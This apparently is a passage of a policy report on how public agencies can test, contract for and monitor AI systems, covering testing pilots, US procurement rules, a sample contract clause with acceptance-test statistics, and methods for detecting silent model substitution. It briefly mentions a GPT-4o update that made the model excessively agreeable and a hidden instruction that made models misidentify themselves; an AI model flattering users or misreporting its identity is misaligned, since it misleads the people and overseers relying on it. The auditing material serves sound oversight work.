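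There is little public sign yet of what these plans have produced. Recent news about USAi has mostly been about its price. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA began charging agencies a platform fee plus the cost of their usage at the start of September 2026. In October, GSA's Ryan Palmer argued that the service was worth paying for because GSA handles the "boring" work of buying and testing. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) quotes him on plans to standardise usage data and to move from small pilots to "operational use", but includes no test results or finished guidelines.

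Central testing makes sense for questions every agency shares, such as whether a model produces hate speech. For a benefits office, the agreement's tests in real federal work matter most, because they would be closest to the cases it handles.

### NIST's tests on hidden data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, announced on 27 July 2026, is at an earlier stage. It scores volunteers' models on hidden data. The first three tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026).

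NIST plans four phases. In the first, it will accept very few additional tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders. In the second, it will accept a few more. So far, NIST has delivered a design and a first set of tasks, and most of the programme is still to come.

Data owners, as well as developers, can volunteer. An agency could in principle offer some of its own cases as a hidden test and see how several models perform. The benefits office would first have to either get legal permission to share its letters or remove the personal details from them.

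### A prototype for outside assessors

Officials in Australia's pilot assessed their own projects, whereas Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a similar examination for outsiders to carry out. The assessor first uses a chart of responsibilities to identify who should be accountable for each stage of a project, from the original idea to monitoring after launch. The assessor then interviews those people and collects data, code and documents. For each stage, the assessor separately scores how the team worked and what it produced, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A final report grades the whole system and recommends improvements.

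The researchers tried the method on a tool that a public agency was still testing to help allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people: three who had built the tool and were introducing it, one leader, and three staff who would use it. They also interviewed four people at a large company about a tool it had already abandoned, which labelled business documents. Each interview lasted one to two hours, so the housing case took seven to 14 hours of interviews, plus time for analysis.

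The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. One of the housing staff wanted to know about the tool's downstream effects on people, but had no way to get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some knowledge had been lost between them. At the company, managers had pushed for the labelling tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and a designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation has the resources for only one assessment, it should probably have it done at the start, when little is lost by abandoning a bad idea.

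The researchers tried only half of their method. They did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documents, so they relied entirely on what staff told them. They also did not interview anyone in need of housing. One staff member, who had struggled with some of the questions, doubted that people who needed housing would understand them.

Kim and colleagues then gave a ten-minute presentation of the method to six experts they had found through their own contacts. Three worked in financial services, two in car manufacturing and one at a non-profit. Most found the method comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily, though none had used it. One expert, however, found it too general, and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. Three expected that assessors might make errors or reach inconsistent judgements. One could not imagine any organisation they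 had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

That last objection may matter less in government, where a legislature or ministry can order an assessment. The researchers have put their materials online for anyone to use. They leave it to future studies to test whether organisations follow the recommendations and whether their systems improve. The researchers' funders included NIST and a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services.

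### How the designs compare

| Programme | Outside tester? | Published findings | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot | Yes, specialist firms | Methods, costs in hours and case studies, but no overall results | Sandbox, guidelines and accreditation of testers |
| Australia's pilot | No, agencies assessed themselves | Survey results, times and complaints | Revised form and guidance |
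| USAi agreement | GSA tests vendors' models, with help from NIST | Plans for guidelines, tools and checklists | Platform continues as a paid service |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Yes, NIST | First tasks and planned phases | Three more phases planned |
| Carnegie Mellon prototype | Yes, university researchers | Findings from interviews, but no performance data | Materials online, longer studies proposed |

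Singapore's design gives an agency the best evidence about a particular application, because an outsider runs the application and sees what it does. Australia was more open about how its method had failed, which is why DTA knew what to fix. A future pilot could combine the two by having an outside firm test the claims in an agency's assessment and publishing the results.

Such a pilot should also retest each application after the agency has fixed the faults. Without retesting, the best evidence that assurance improves public services is that some Australian officials said they had changed their projects and a few of Singapore's participants came back.

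## How can a contract require proof that an AI system works?

The organisations in Singapore's and Australia's pilots volunteered, but a public buyer can require testing by refusing to sign a contract, or to pay, until the vendor's system has passed a test. How much proof the buyer can demand depends on when it asks.

### The stages of a purchase

When the benefits office first identifies a need, no vendor is involved and the office has full control. It can decide what counts as an error and start setting letters aside for a test. It can also measure how often its own staff misfile letters, so that it can tell whether 94% accuracy would be an improvement. In the United States, federal agencies must assemble a team of specialists at this stage under M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB),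 the White House office that sets management rules for agencies.

During market research, vendors readily give demonstrations to get attention, but they choose what to show. OMB therefore tells agencies to seek tests that closely reflect real working conditions, including the agency's own computer network. A vendor can decline such a test at this stage and still bid later.

The office's best opportunity to require proof is the tender, the document that invites bids, because several firms want the contract and each has to accept the terms or drop out. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) describe three ways a buyer can make a principle enforceable, as a mandatory requirement, a criterion for scoring bids or a condition of acceptance. The benefits office might require every system to let staff overrule it, give more points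 to systems that miss fewer appeals, and pay only after the winner has passed a test on hidden letters. Abbasi and colleagues based their scheme on earlier research and have not tried it on a real purchase.

Public buyers generally have to judge bids by the criteria they announced, so a test left out of the tender is hard to add later.

When the bids arrive, the office can test every finalist's system on the same letters. Under M-25-22, agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" before they choose. A firm that refuses the test will probably lose to one that agrees. If the only bidder refuses, the office can only threaten to cancel the purchase.

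The office has less bargaining power once it awards the contract, because the other bidders have gone. If the signed contract doesn't give the office the right to test the system, it can do so only if the vendor agrees. The office regains some power at acceptance, when the vendor has delivered the system and wants to be paid, but only if the contract makes payment depend on the test.

The office can also ask for evidence when the contract comes up for renewal, provided it could leave the vendor. It can't credibly threaten to leave if its staff have forgotten how to sort letters by hand and only the vendor can export the records. OMB requires contract terms that keep switching affordable, such as the right to move data and models elsewhere.

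### What American federal rules demand

OMB's memo M-25-21, issued with M-25-22 on 3 April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions with legal or significant effects on matters such as access to government programmes. These practices include testing before use and an impact assessment, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. Agencies must stop or pause a high-impact use that does not comply, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

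It is debatable whether letter-sorting qualifies. The model does not decide claims, but a claimant could be denied a hearing if it misfiles her appeal. The agency itself decides whether the use qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists observes that M-25-21 gives agencies more discretion than the Biden-era memo it replaced, which makes consistent implementation harder.

M-25-22 comes closest to requiring proof that an AI system works. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use test data it has defined itself. That data should resemble real use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The vendor must provide the access and time needed for the evaluation.

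The memo does let an agency leave the testing to the vendor "when most appropriate", if the agency watches closely and gets enough detail for someone to verify or reproduce the results, where practicable. OMB only encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version when a new one performs badly, and only asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. The memo excludes AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. It has applied to new solicitations and renewals of older contracts since 30 September 2025.

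The third memo, M-26-04, concerns what President Trump calls "woke AI". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires language models bought by agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request four things from vendors:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes benchmark scores
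- guides for users
- a way to report bad outputs

None of these is a test on the agency's own work. An agency may ask for more, such as the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, but the evidence still comes from the vendor. Lawfare criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". The second criticism goes too far, since OMB asks agencies to amend existing contracts before extending them, though only "to the extent practicable".

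All three memos appear to remain in force. The Department of Energy (2026) described them as current policy in a May letter on buying AI. In October the Pentagon told its acquisition leaders that compliance with the neutrality rules was mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). M-26-04 will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

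The memos tell agencies what to put in contracts, while GSA has written a contract clause, 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that stands until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

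The clause lets the government run automated assessments of the model for truthfulness, bias, safety and any other factor it chooses, and suspend use at any time. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government can also run its own benchmarks on the system as configured for its users. This matters because a vendor's demonstration model may have different instructions, filters or search tools from the one staff use.

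Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. If another company controls the model and retires it, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

The clause went through two public drafts before this version. In March 2026 GSA proposed to allow only American AI systems and to claim a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". By June it had dropped both proposals and added protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully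 calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). In the final version, GSA mostly omits the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for reasonable efforts towards factual answers. GSA made concessions on ownership, liability and ideology, but it kept the right to test and strengthened the right to suspend, which in the June draft lasted only until the contractor fixed the problem.

A clause written for every language model cannot define what counts as an error in sorting letters or set a pass mark for that task. The benefits office would have to do both in its own order.

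### Europe, Britain and the IEEE standard

Under the European Union's AI Act, public bodies that use high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs and register their use. Before first use, they must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. Systems that decide who is eligible for benefits are high-risk. But the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, and its preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example, so most of these duties probably wouldn't apply to the letter-sorting model.

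Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as benefits until December 2027 at the latest. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 has since revised the schedule for several high-risk obligations. A multi-year contract should therefore require compliance from the start instead of relying on the legal date.

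A buyer can also use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a Commission-backed group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Both are voluntary, and the buyer attaches the relevant version to an ordinary contract, which still has to cover matters such as price and liability.

British guidance on buying AI, published in 2020, advises public bodies to describe the problem they want solved and leave the choice of technology open. The Procurement Act 2023 is more useful for enforcement because it requires buyers to set at least three key performance indicators for most contracts worth over £5 million, assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the result. The rate of missed appeals could be one of these indicators. The Act does not require anyone outside the supplier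 to measure that rate, so the contract would need to require independent measurement.

IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes a process for public agencies to buy AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. It can help an inexperienced office ask for evidence at the right time, but the office still needs to decide how much evidence is enough.

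### A clause for the benefits office

A usable clause has seven parts. In plain words, the benefits office's might read:

1. **Task and errors.** The system sorts each letter into one of the office's categories. A missed appeal is an appeal that the system puts anywhere else. A false alarm is any other letter that it labels an appeal.
2. **Test letters.** The office owns the test letters and draws them at random from recent post. The vendor may not read them, train on them or keep copies after the test.
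3. **Pass mark.** The system must miss none of 149 appeals and give no more than 25 false alarms on 500 other letters.
4. **Outside tester.** The office may appoint a tester that does not compete with the vendor. The vendor gives the tester access to the live system and a record of its version and settings.
5. **Changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions or its settings, and keeps the old version running during that time. It may install an urgent security fix at once if it tells the office the same day.
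6. **Repeat test.** Each new version must reach the same pass mark on new letters before it replaces the old one.
7. **Failure.** The office pays nothing until the system passes. After a failure, the vendor has 30 days to improve the system and try once more on new letters. After a second failure, the office may leave without charge and recover its reasonable costs of switching.

The limit on false alarms is there because a system that labelled every letter an appeal would never miss one.

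The fifth part goes further than GSA's clause, which requires notice within seven days after the contractor identifies a material change that makes the model less accurate, less safe or more biased. Under GSA's clause, the notice can therefore come after the change. A contractor that believes its new version is better would have nothing to report, even if that version were worse at recognising appeals. The office also needs a way to detect unreported changes.

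GSA's clause thoroughly covers what the contractor must delete, including fine-tuned models and backup copies, and requires a written record. But the deadline for deletion is the end of the contract. The vendor needs to delete test letters after each test, or they will still be on its servers when it trains the next version.

The contract needs a remedy worth enforcing if the system fails. OMB advises agencies to state that its transparency requirements are "material" to payment, which supports termination if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. The benefits office should also state that meeting its pass mark is material to payment. GSA caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning a failed system at 25% of the order, so on a $400,000 order the office could recover at most $100,000. Withholding payment until the system passes is simpler than recovering money afterwards.

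### How many letters are enough?

Suppose the vendor claims that its model misses at most 2% of appeals. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the model would recognise any one appeal with probability 0.98. It would recognise n randomly chosen appeals in a row with probability 0.98ⁿ. The office wants this to be no more than 5%, so that a system with a miss rate of 2% or worse would rarely pass by luck:

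0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

The office therefore needs 149 appeals with no misses to reach 95% confidence. This confidence level is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

If the office wants to allow one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss, which is n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹. The total first drops below 5% at 236 appeals. For a test that allows no misses, a rough rule is to divide three by the claimed error rate, which gives 150 appeals for a claim of 2% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

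The test is hard on honest vendors. A system that missed exactly 2% of appeals, just as its vendor had promised, would fail 95% of the time. Even a much better one could easily fail a short test:

| Appeals in test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 2% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% | 22% | 47% |
| 236 | 1 | 4.9% | 32% | 67% |
| 500 | 4 | 2.8% | 44% | 89% |

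A confident vendor should therefore ask for a longer test. It might instead propose that the office reject the system only on strong evidence against the claim, such as seven or more misses in 149. A system with a true miss rate of 2% would then pass 97% of the time, but one with a rate of 4% would still pass 61% of the time. The contract must say who bears the risk of a misleading test result caused by chance, and for letters with legal deadlines that should probably be the vendor.

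The office also has to fix the number of letters and attempts in advance. If it began with 149 appeals, found one miss and then extended the test to 236, a system that misses 2% of appeals would have a 7.5% chance of passing. Allowing two attempts at 149 appeals, as the seventh part of the clause does, would give that system a 9.6% chance. Using 182 appeals in each attempt, with no misses allowed, would lower the chance to 5%. Testing several bidders creates the same problem. If five systems each missed 2% of appeals, there would be a 22% chance that at least one made no misses on 149, so the office should test the winner on new letters at acceptance.

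All of these figures assume that the test appeals are a random sample of the ones the system will receive. Suppose a tenth of appeals are handwritten, and the model misses 30% of those but only 0.5% of typed ones, for an overall miss rate of 3.45%. On a random sample of 149 appeals, it would have about a 0.5% chance of passing. If the office sampled only typed letters sent through its website, the chance would be 47%, yet the certificate would show the same arithmetic.

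Taking the sample from letters that staff have already filed as appeals would save time, but it would leave out the appeals they misfiled, which may be the hardest to recognise. If 5% of unsorted letters are appeals, finding 149 means reading about 2,980 letters, which would take about 100 hours at two minutes each.

The calculation is invalid if the test letters leak to the vendor. A vendor that had all 149 letters could store the right answers and pass every time, however badly its system handled new letters. If it had seen 100 of them, only the other 49 would count as evidence, and a perfect score on 49 letters supports only the claim that the error rate is at most about 6%. The office should use each letter in only one test, unless it runs the model on its own machines or in a secure enclave.

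If a test allows no misses, even a perfect system would fail it if staff had wrongly marked one ordinary letter as an appeal. The contract should therefore name someone to settle disputed letters without knowing how the system classified them.

### Objections

Small vendors may not be able to afford repeated tests and paperwork, but under the clause above, the office finds and labels the letters and runs the test. The vendor mainly has to provide access, and a few hundred letters cost little to process. Much of the burden on small firms comes from obligations that a main contractor passes down to its suppliers. GSA reduced these in its final version, which applies them only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A test on hidden letters could also help an unknown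 firm win on results, without a famous name or an expensive certificate. But a firm that sold to 20 agencies might face 20 different procedures, so agencies should share one procedure and change only the cases.

Testing also takes time. Many tests in Singapore's pilot took two to four weeks, and a slow purchase can leave an office using an older and worse system. Federal agencies can avoid some of the delay by running the acceptance test while they wait for the security approval they already need before switching a system on. Updates are harder to handle, since an office that retested every small change would always be using an outdated version. The contract could allow a shorter test for minor updates, as GSA does with its 15-day window, although vendors would then have a reason to call their updates minor.

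Firms also worry about trade secrets. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights where practicable, and the June draft of GSA's clause exempted contractors from disclosing weights, source code or trade secrets. An acceptance test needs none of these, because the tester only sends letters and counts the answers. The trade-secret objection is stronger when an agency wants to know why a system fails. GSA's clause partly meets this need by requiring a summary of the steps an AI agent took and the sources it retrieved, as far as the system records them, though it describes such a summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

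The most serious objection is that a benefits office has little power over a large AI company. It often has no contract with one, because agencies commonly buy through resellers and software integrators. OMB accepts that how much an agency can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Whatever an integrator has promised the office, it can't stop the developer from retiring a model.

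Offices that buy together through GSA can get terms that none could obtain alone, since GSA can set terms for much of the federal government. But even GSA had to settle for "reasonable efforts" on access to new models, and Zava, who recommends the clause to private buyers, cautions them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. An office can still require that any replacement model the integrator chooses pass the test before payments continue.

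An office can finish testing in time if it prepares. According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An integrator that took the full five business days to pass this on would have left its customers 54 days. That would have been enough for a test of two to four weeks and a second attempt, but only if the new letters were already labelled.

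An office that needs more control could run an open-weight model on machines it controls, so that nobody could change or retire the model without its agreement. The office would have to maintain the system itself and might give up some performance. When a contractor passes its obligations down, GSA's clause exempts fully open models from the rules on foreign control, but not models that publish only their weights. This could exclude some of the best open-weight models, which are Chinese.

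## How can an agency tell which model it is being served?

The benefits office's contract requires the vendor to announce changes to the model, but the office can't enforce this if it can't tell when the model has changed. The office sends a letter to the model over the internet and gets back a category. The company running the model could update, compress or replace it without the office seeing a difference. Other agencies are in the same position, since officials told GAO that they buy AI as a service, with the vendor supplying outputs on an ongoing basis.

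If a model changes without the agency's knowledge, the agency can't rely on earlier tests, because a laboratory's report may accurately describe a version that is no longer in use. If the agency repeats the test and gets a lower score, it won't know whether the laboratory made a mistake, the two used different methods or the model had changed.

### Honest and dishonest changes

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the model behind a name can change without any bad intent. The name is only an address for a set of weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, settings, software and hardware, which the provider maintains on its own schedule. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

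Sometimes even the provider doesn't know what it is serving. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

Providers also have a financial motive to secretly substitute a smaller or compressed model, which costs less to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an unofficial reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers matching those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. The reseller was not a government contractor, but agencies often buy through intermediaries too.

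### Labels and fixed prompts

The easiest check is to read the version label that comes with each answer, but the agency has to trust the vendor to report it accurately. The label can also be hard to interpret. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 labels from OpenAI's service between March and May 2026, using the same prompt, settings and account each time. Even a model name with a fixed date returned at least 37 different labels, and no label accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers for any model. The label also depends on the hardware and software, so these differences don't show that OpenAI kept swapping models. An agency that investigated every new label would be investigating constantly.

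An agency can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues got several models to misidentify themselves by adding a hidden instruction that they were Meta's Llama.

Fixed test prompts provide some independent evidence. The office could send the same 500 letters every month and would soon notice if a much weaker model had been substituted. But with scores around 94%, chance alone could produce a gap of about three percentage points between two tests that each used a fresh sample of 500 letters. Compressing a model often changes its score by less than that. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and 77.8% after compression. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts, send them to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

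### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two identical copies can answer the same prompt differently. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical test to compare answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference copy, such as published weights running on a trusted machine. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, where P is the reference copy's distribution of answers and Q is the service's.

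The test statistic measures how far apart the sets are. Gao and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt position by position and count the matching tokens. Leaving out a scaling factor, the statistic is:

D = average matches within the reference set + average matches within the service's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

If the distributions are the same, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, and so do two from the service, but an answer from the reference and one from the service match at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

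To test whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor pools all the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D. If four of 1,000 such random splits produce a D of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.004. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a limit, α, set in advance.

The test can wrongly flag an honest service, which happens with probability α, or miss a real change. In simulations with α at 5% and an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression, so it typically missed about 23% of them. Passing the test therefore does not prove that a service runs the right model.

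Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost a dollar or less. They found that 11 of the 31 services differed from the weights Meta had published. With the false-alarm rate set at 1% per test, they would have expected less than one false alarm. Every Perplexity service they tested failed, while all those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, but the paper states that the team shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

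A service can have a different distribution without performing worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services' distributions was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. An agency can use the test to detect a change, but it then has to find out whether the change matters for its own work.

### Part-time substitution

A provider can make detection harder by substituting a different model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its compressed version. When 20% came from the compressed version, Gao's test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would have wrongly flagged an honest provider. With smaller models, the test rarely detected the substitution even when every answer came from the compressed version.

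Researchers have since found more sensitive methods. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many queries an auditor needs. If the provider diverts a share ε of requests, and each diverted answer gives itself away with probability q, the chance that m queries all miss is about e^(−εqm). To keep that chance down to δ, the auditor needs:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

With a heavily compressed version of a very small Qwen model, the chance of flagging a substituted answer (q) was 0.42 on a well-chosen prompt. At that rate, an auditor would need 72 queries to have a 95% chance of catching a provider that diverted a tenth of requests to the compressed model. On a poorly chosen prompt, q was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%, so the answers were almost useless as evidence.

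*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish providers that substitute another model part of the time from honest providers that use different settings. A changed setting tends to shift all the answers slightly, whereas part-time substitution leaves most of them unchanged and adds a few that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The method looks for those unlikely answers.

For open-weight models, an auditor can also remove most of the randomness. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the service and the auditor's reference copy use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and the few mismatches come from small differences in how computers round numbers. The method detected heavy compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. If a service doesn't accept a seed, the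 auditor can ask it to always choose the most likely token.

### Signed answers

Hardware attestation provides the strongest evidence because the auditor doesn't have to infer which model is running from the text it produces. A service running in a secure enclave can sign each answer, and if the enclave's measurement covers the weights, hidden instructions and settings as well as the software, the auditor can detect a change to any of them.

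When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an enclave, it handled 2.9% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% less with one. The slowdown is therefore tolerable for a busy service, but the vendor has to agree to provide attestation. Ristea and Mavroudis also warn that attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

### When no reference copy exists

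An agency can't run its own copy of a closed model as a reference, but if it buys through a reseller, it can use the developer's own service instead. *KBF* (2026) takes this approach and compares the two services' knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its main experiment and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself, although 16 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

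An agency that buys directly from the developer has to compare the service's current answers with its past ones. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a monitoring service they run that does this. It stores answers to a fixed set of prompts, resends them every few hours and adds up the evidence of change. Once the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and uses the latest answers as the new baseline. In trials, the service detected a new model, new software or compression at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a slight change in the temperature setting.

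Each of those checks takes 800 short requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues need far fewer because they look for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one word appears every time. If an agency sends five such prompts three times each, an unchanged model with perfect ties has a 25% chance of giving the same first word all three times on any one prompt, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so on all five.

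Daily monitoring of 53 services over 23 days detected lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents per service per year, though most of these models were cheap. The method fails if the service hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first word of the model's output.

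Other changes remain unexplained. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word. They found 37 suspected changes across 189 services in just over four months, but none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace reported these probabilities.

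### A procedure for the benefits office

The benefits office could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Staff write 300 fictional letters, many of them ambiguous, because a model's answers to easy letters rarely change. They keep these separate from the hidden letters in the acceptance test.
2. During the week of the acceptance test, the vendor agrees to freeze the system. The office sends each fictional letter 40 times, at different hours, and stores the answers and settings. This shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
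3. Every week, the office sends a different batch of 25 letters ten times each, through its ordinary account, and compares the answers with the stored ones.
4. After an alarm, it repeats the comparison, asks the vendor for an explanation and runs the acceptance test on new hidden letters.
5. If the changed system passes, the office stores its answers as a second baseline. It keeps the first one too, because a series of small changes could add up to a large one.

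The office needs a strict threshold. At an α of 5%, weekly checks would produce two or three false alarms a year. At 0.1%, they would produce about one every 19 years, but the office would miss more small changes.

An alarm also doesn't prove that the vendor broke the contract. When Leshin and colleagues' service flagged a change at a company called Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. For announced updates, the office can compare the old and new versions while both are running. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that sends each prompt to both versions and lets the auditor decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate. The auditor then makes a series of imaginary bets that the difference exceeds that limit, and rejects the update if the stake grows twentyfold. This threshold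 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

Stored answers can't reveal a substitution made before the office stored them. The laboratory that tested the model in the spring could help by sending it the same fictional letters and keeping the answers. A determined vendor could still recognise the letters and treat them differently. Changing the batch each week makes this harder, but the vendor has seen all 300 letters by the end of the first week.

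### Use by governments

Two general web searches found no government agency that runs such checks on the models it buys. The searches did not cover news archives or the websites of individual AI safety institutes, so they may have missed an agency that does.

The US testing centre has studied the wider problem of monitoring AI systems after deployment. In 2025 it held three workshops on the subject with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists detecting drift, or gradual change, among the unsolved difficulties. It also reports that best practices and validated methods were still at an early stage, and that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance.

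## What stops public buyers from testing AI before they buy it?

More than 300 American public bodies use a form called the AI FactSheet to find out about AI products they might buy. The GovAI Coalition, which state and local governments founded in 2023, designed the form. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics including the system's training data, its performance and the conditions in which it works badly. The vendor writes the answers, so an official who relies on them is still taking the vendor's word.

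### What vendors leave out

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, and one vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms included no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Other vendors gave a figure without describing the test behind it, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a public data set, so a buyer could not use the forms to compare two products.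 The benefits office's vendor, which claimed 94%, told the office more than most of these vendors told their customers.

In the interviews, vendors explained why they withheld information. The coalition publishes many of the forms, and vendors expected competitors to use public-records requests to get anything else they wrote to a government. Many had also built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know what data that company had used. That justifies leaving a question about training data blank, but not one about performance, because a vendor can test its own product without knowing how the underlying model was trained.

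Some officials wanted the forms to show that a system was good enough for their agency, but the forms seldom did. A finance specialist in a small city did not want technical detail and asked only how the AI would solve the problem. Others used the forms to start a conversation with vendors, and one privacy specialist said a vendor had answered more openly because it knew the questions were not a trap. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that it is accurate. Agencies also fell back on security and management certificates, which cover how a company runs itself, not how its model behaves.

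Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on the forms alone, and advise agencies to add independent audits, trials or tests. Their findings cover what vendors disclose voluntarily, usually in public. A vendor might reveal more in a confidential bid, especially if it would lose the contract by refusing.

### Purchases that skip the review

Many AI purchases never go out to bid. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. In a formal purchase, a city typically invites proposals, scores them, negotiates a contract and, in some places, submits it to a council vote. The employees described several ways that cities acquire AI without some or all of these steps.

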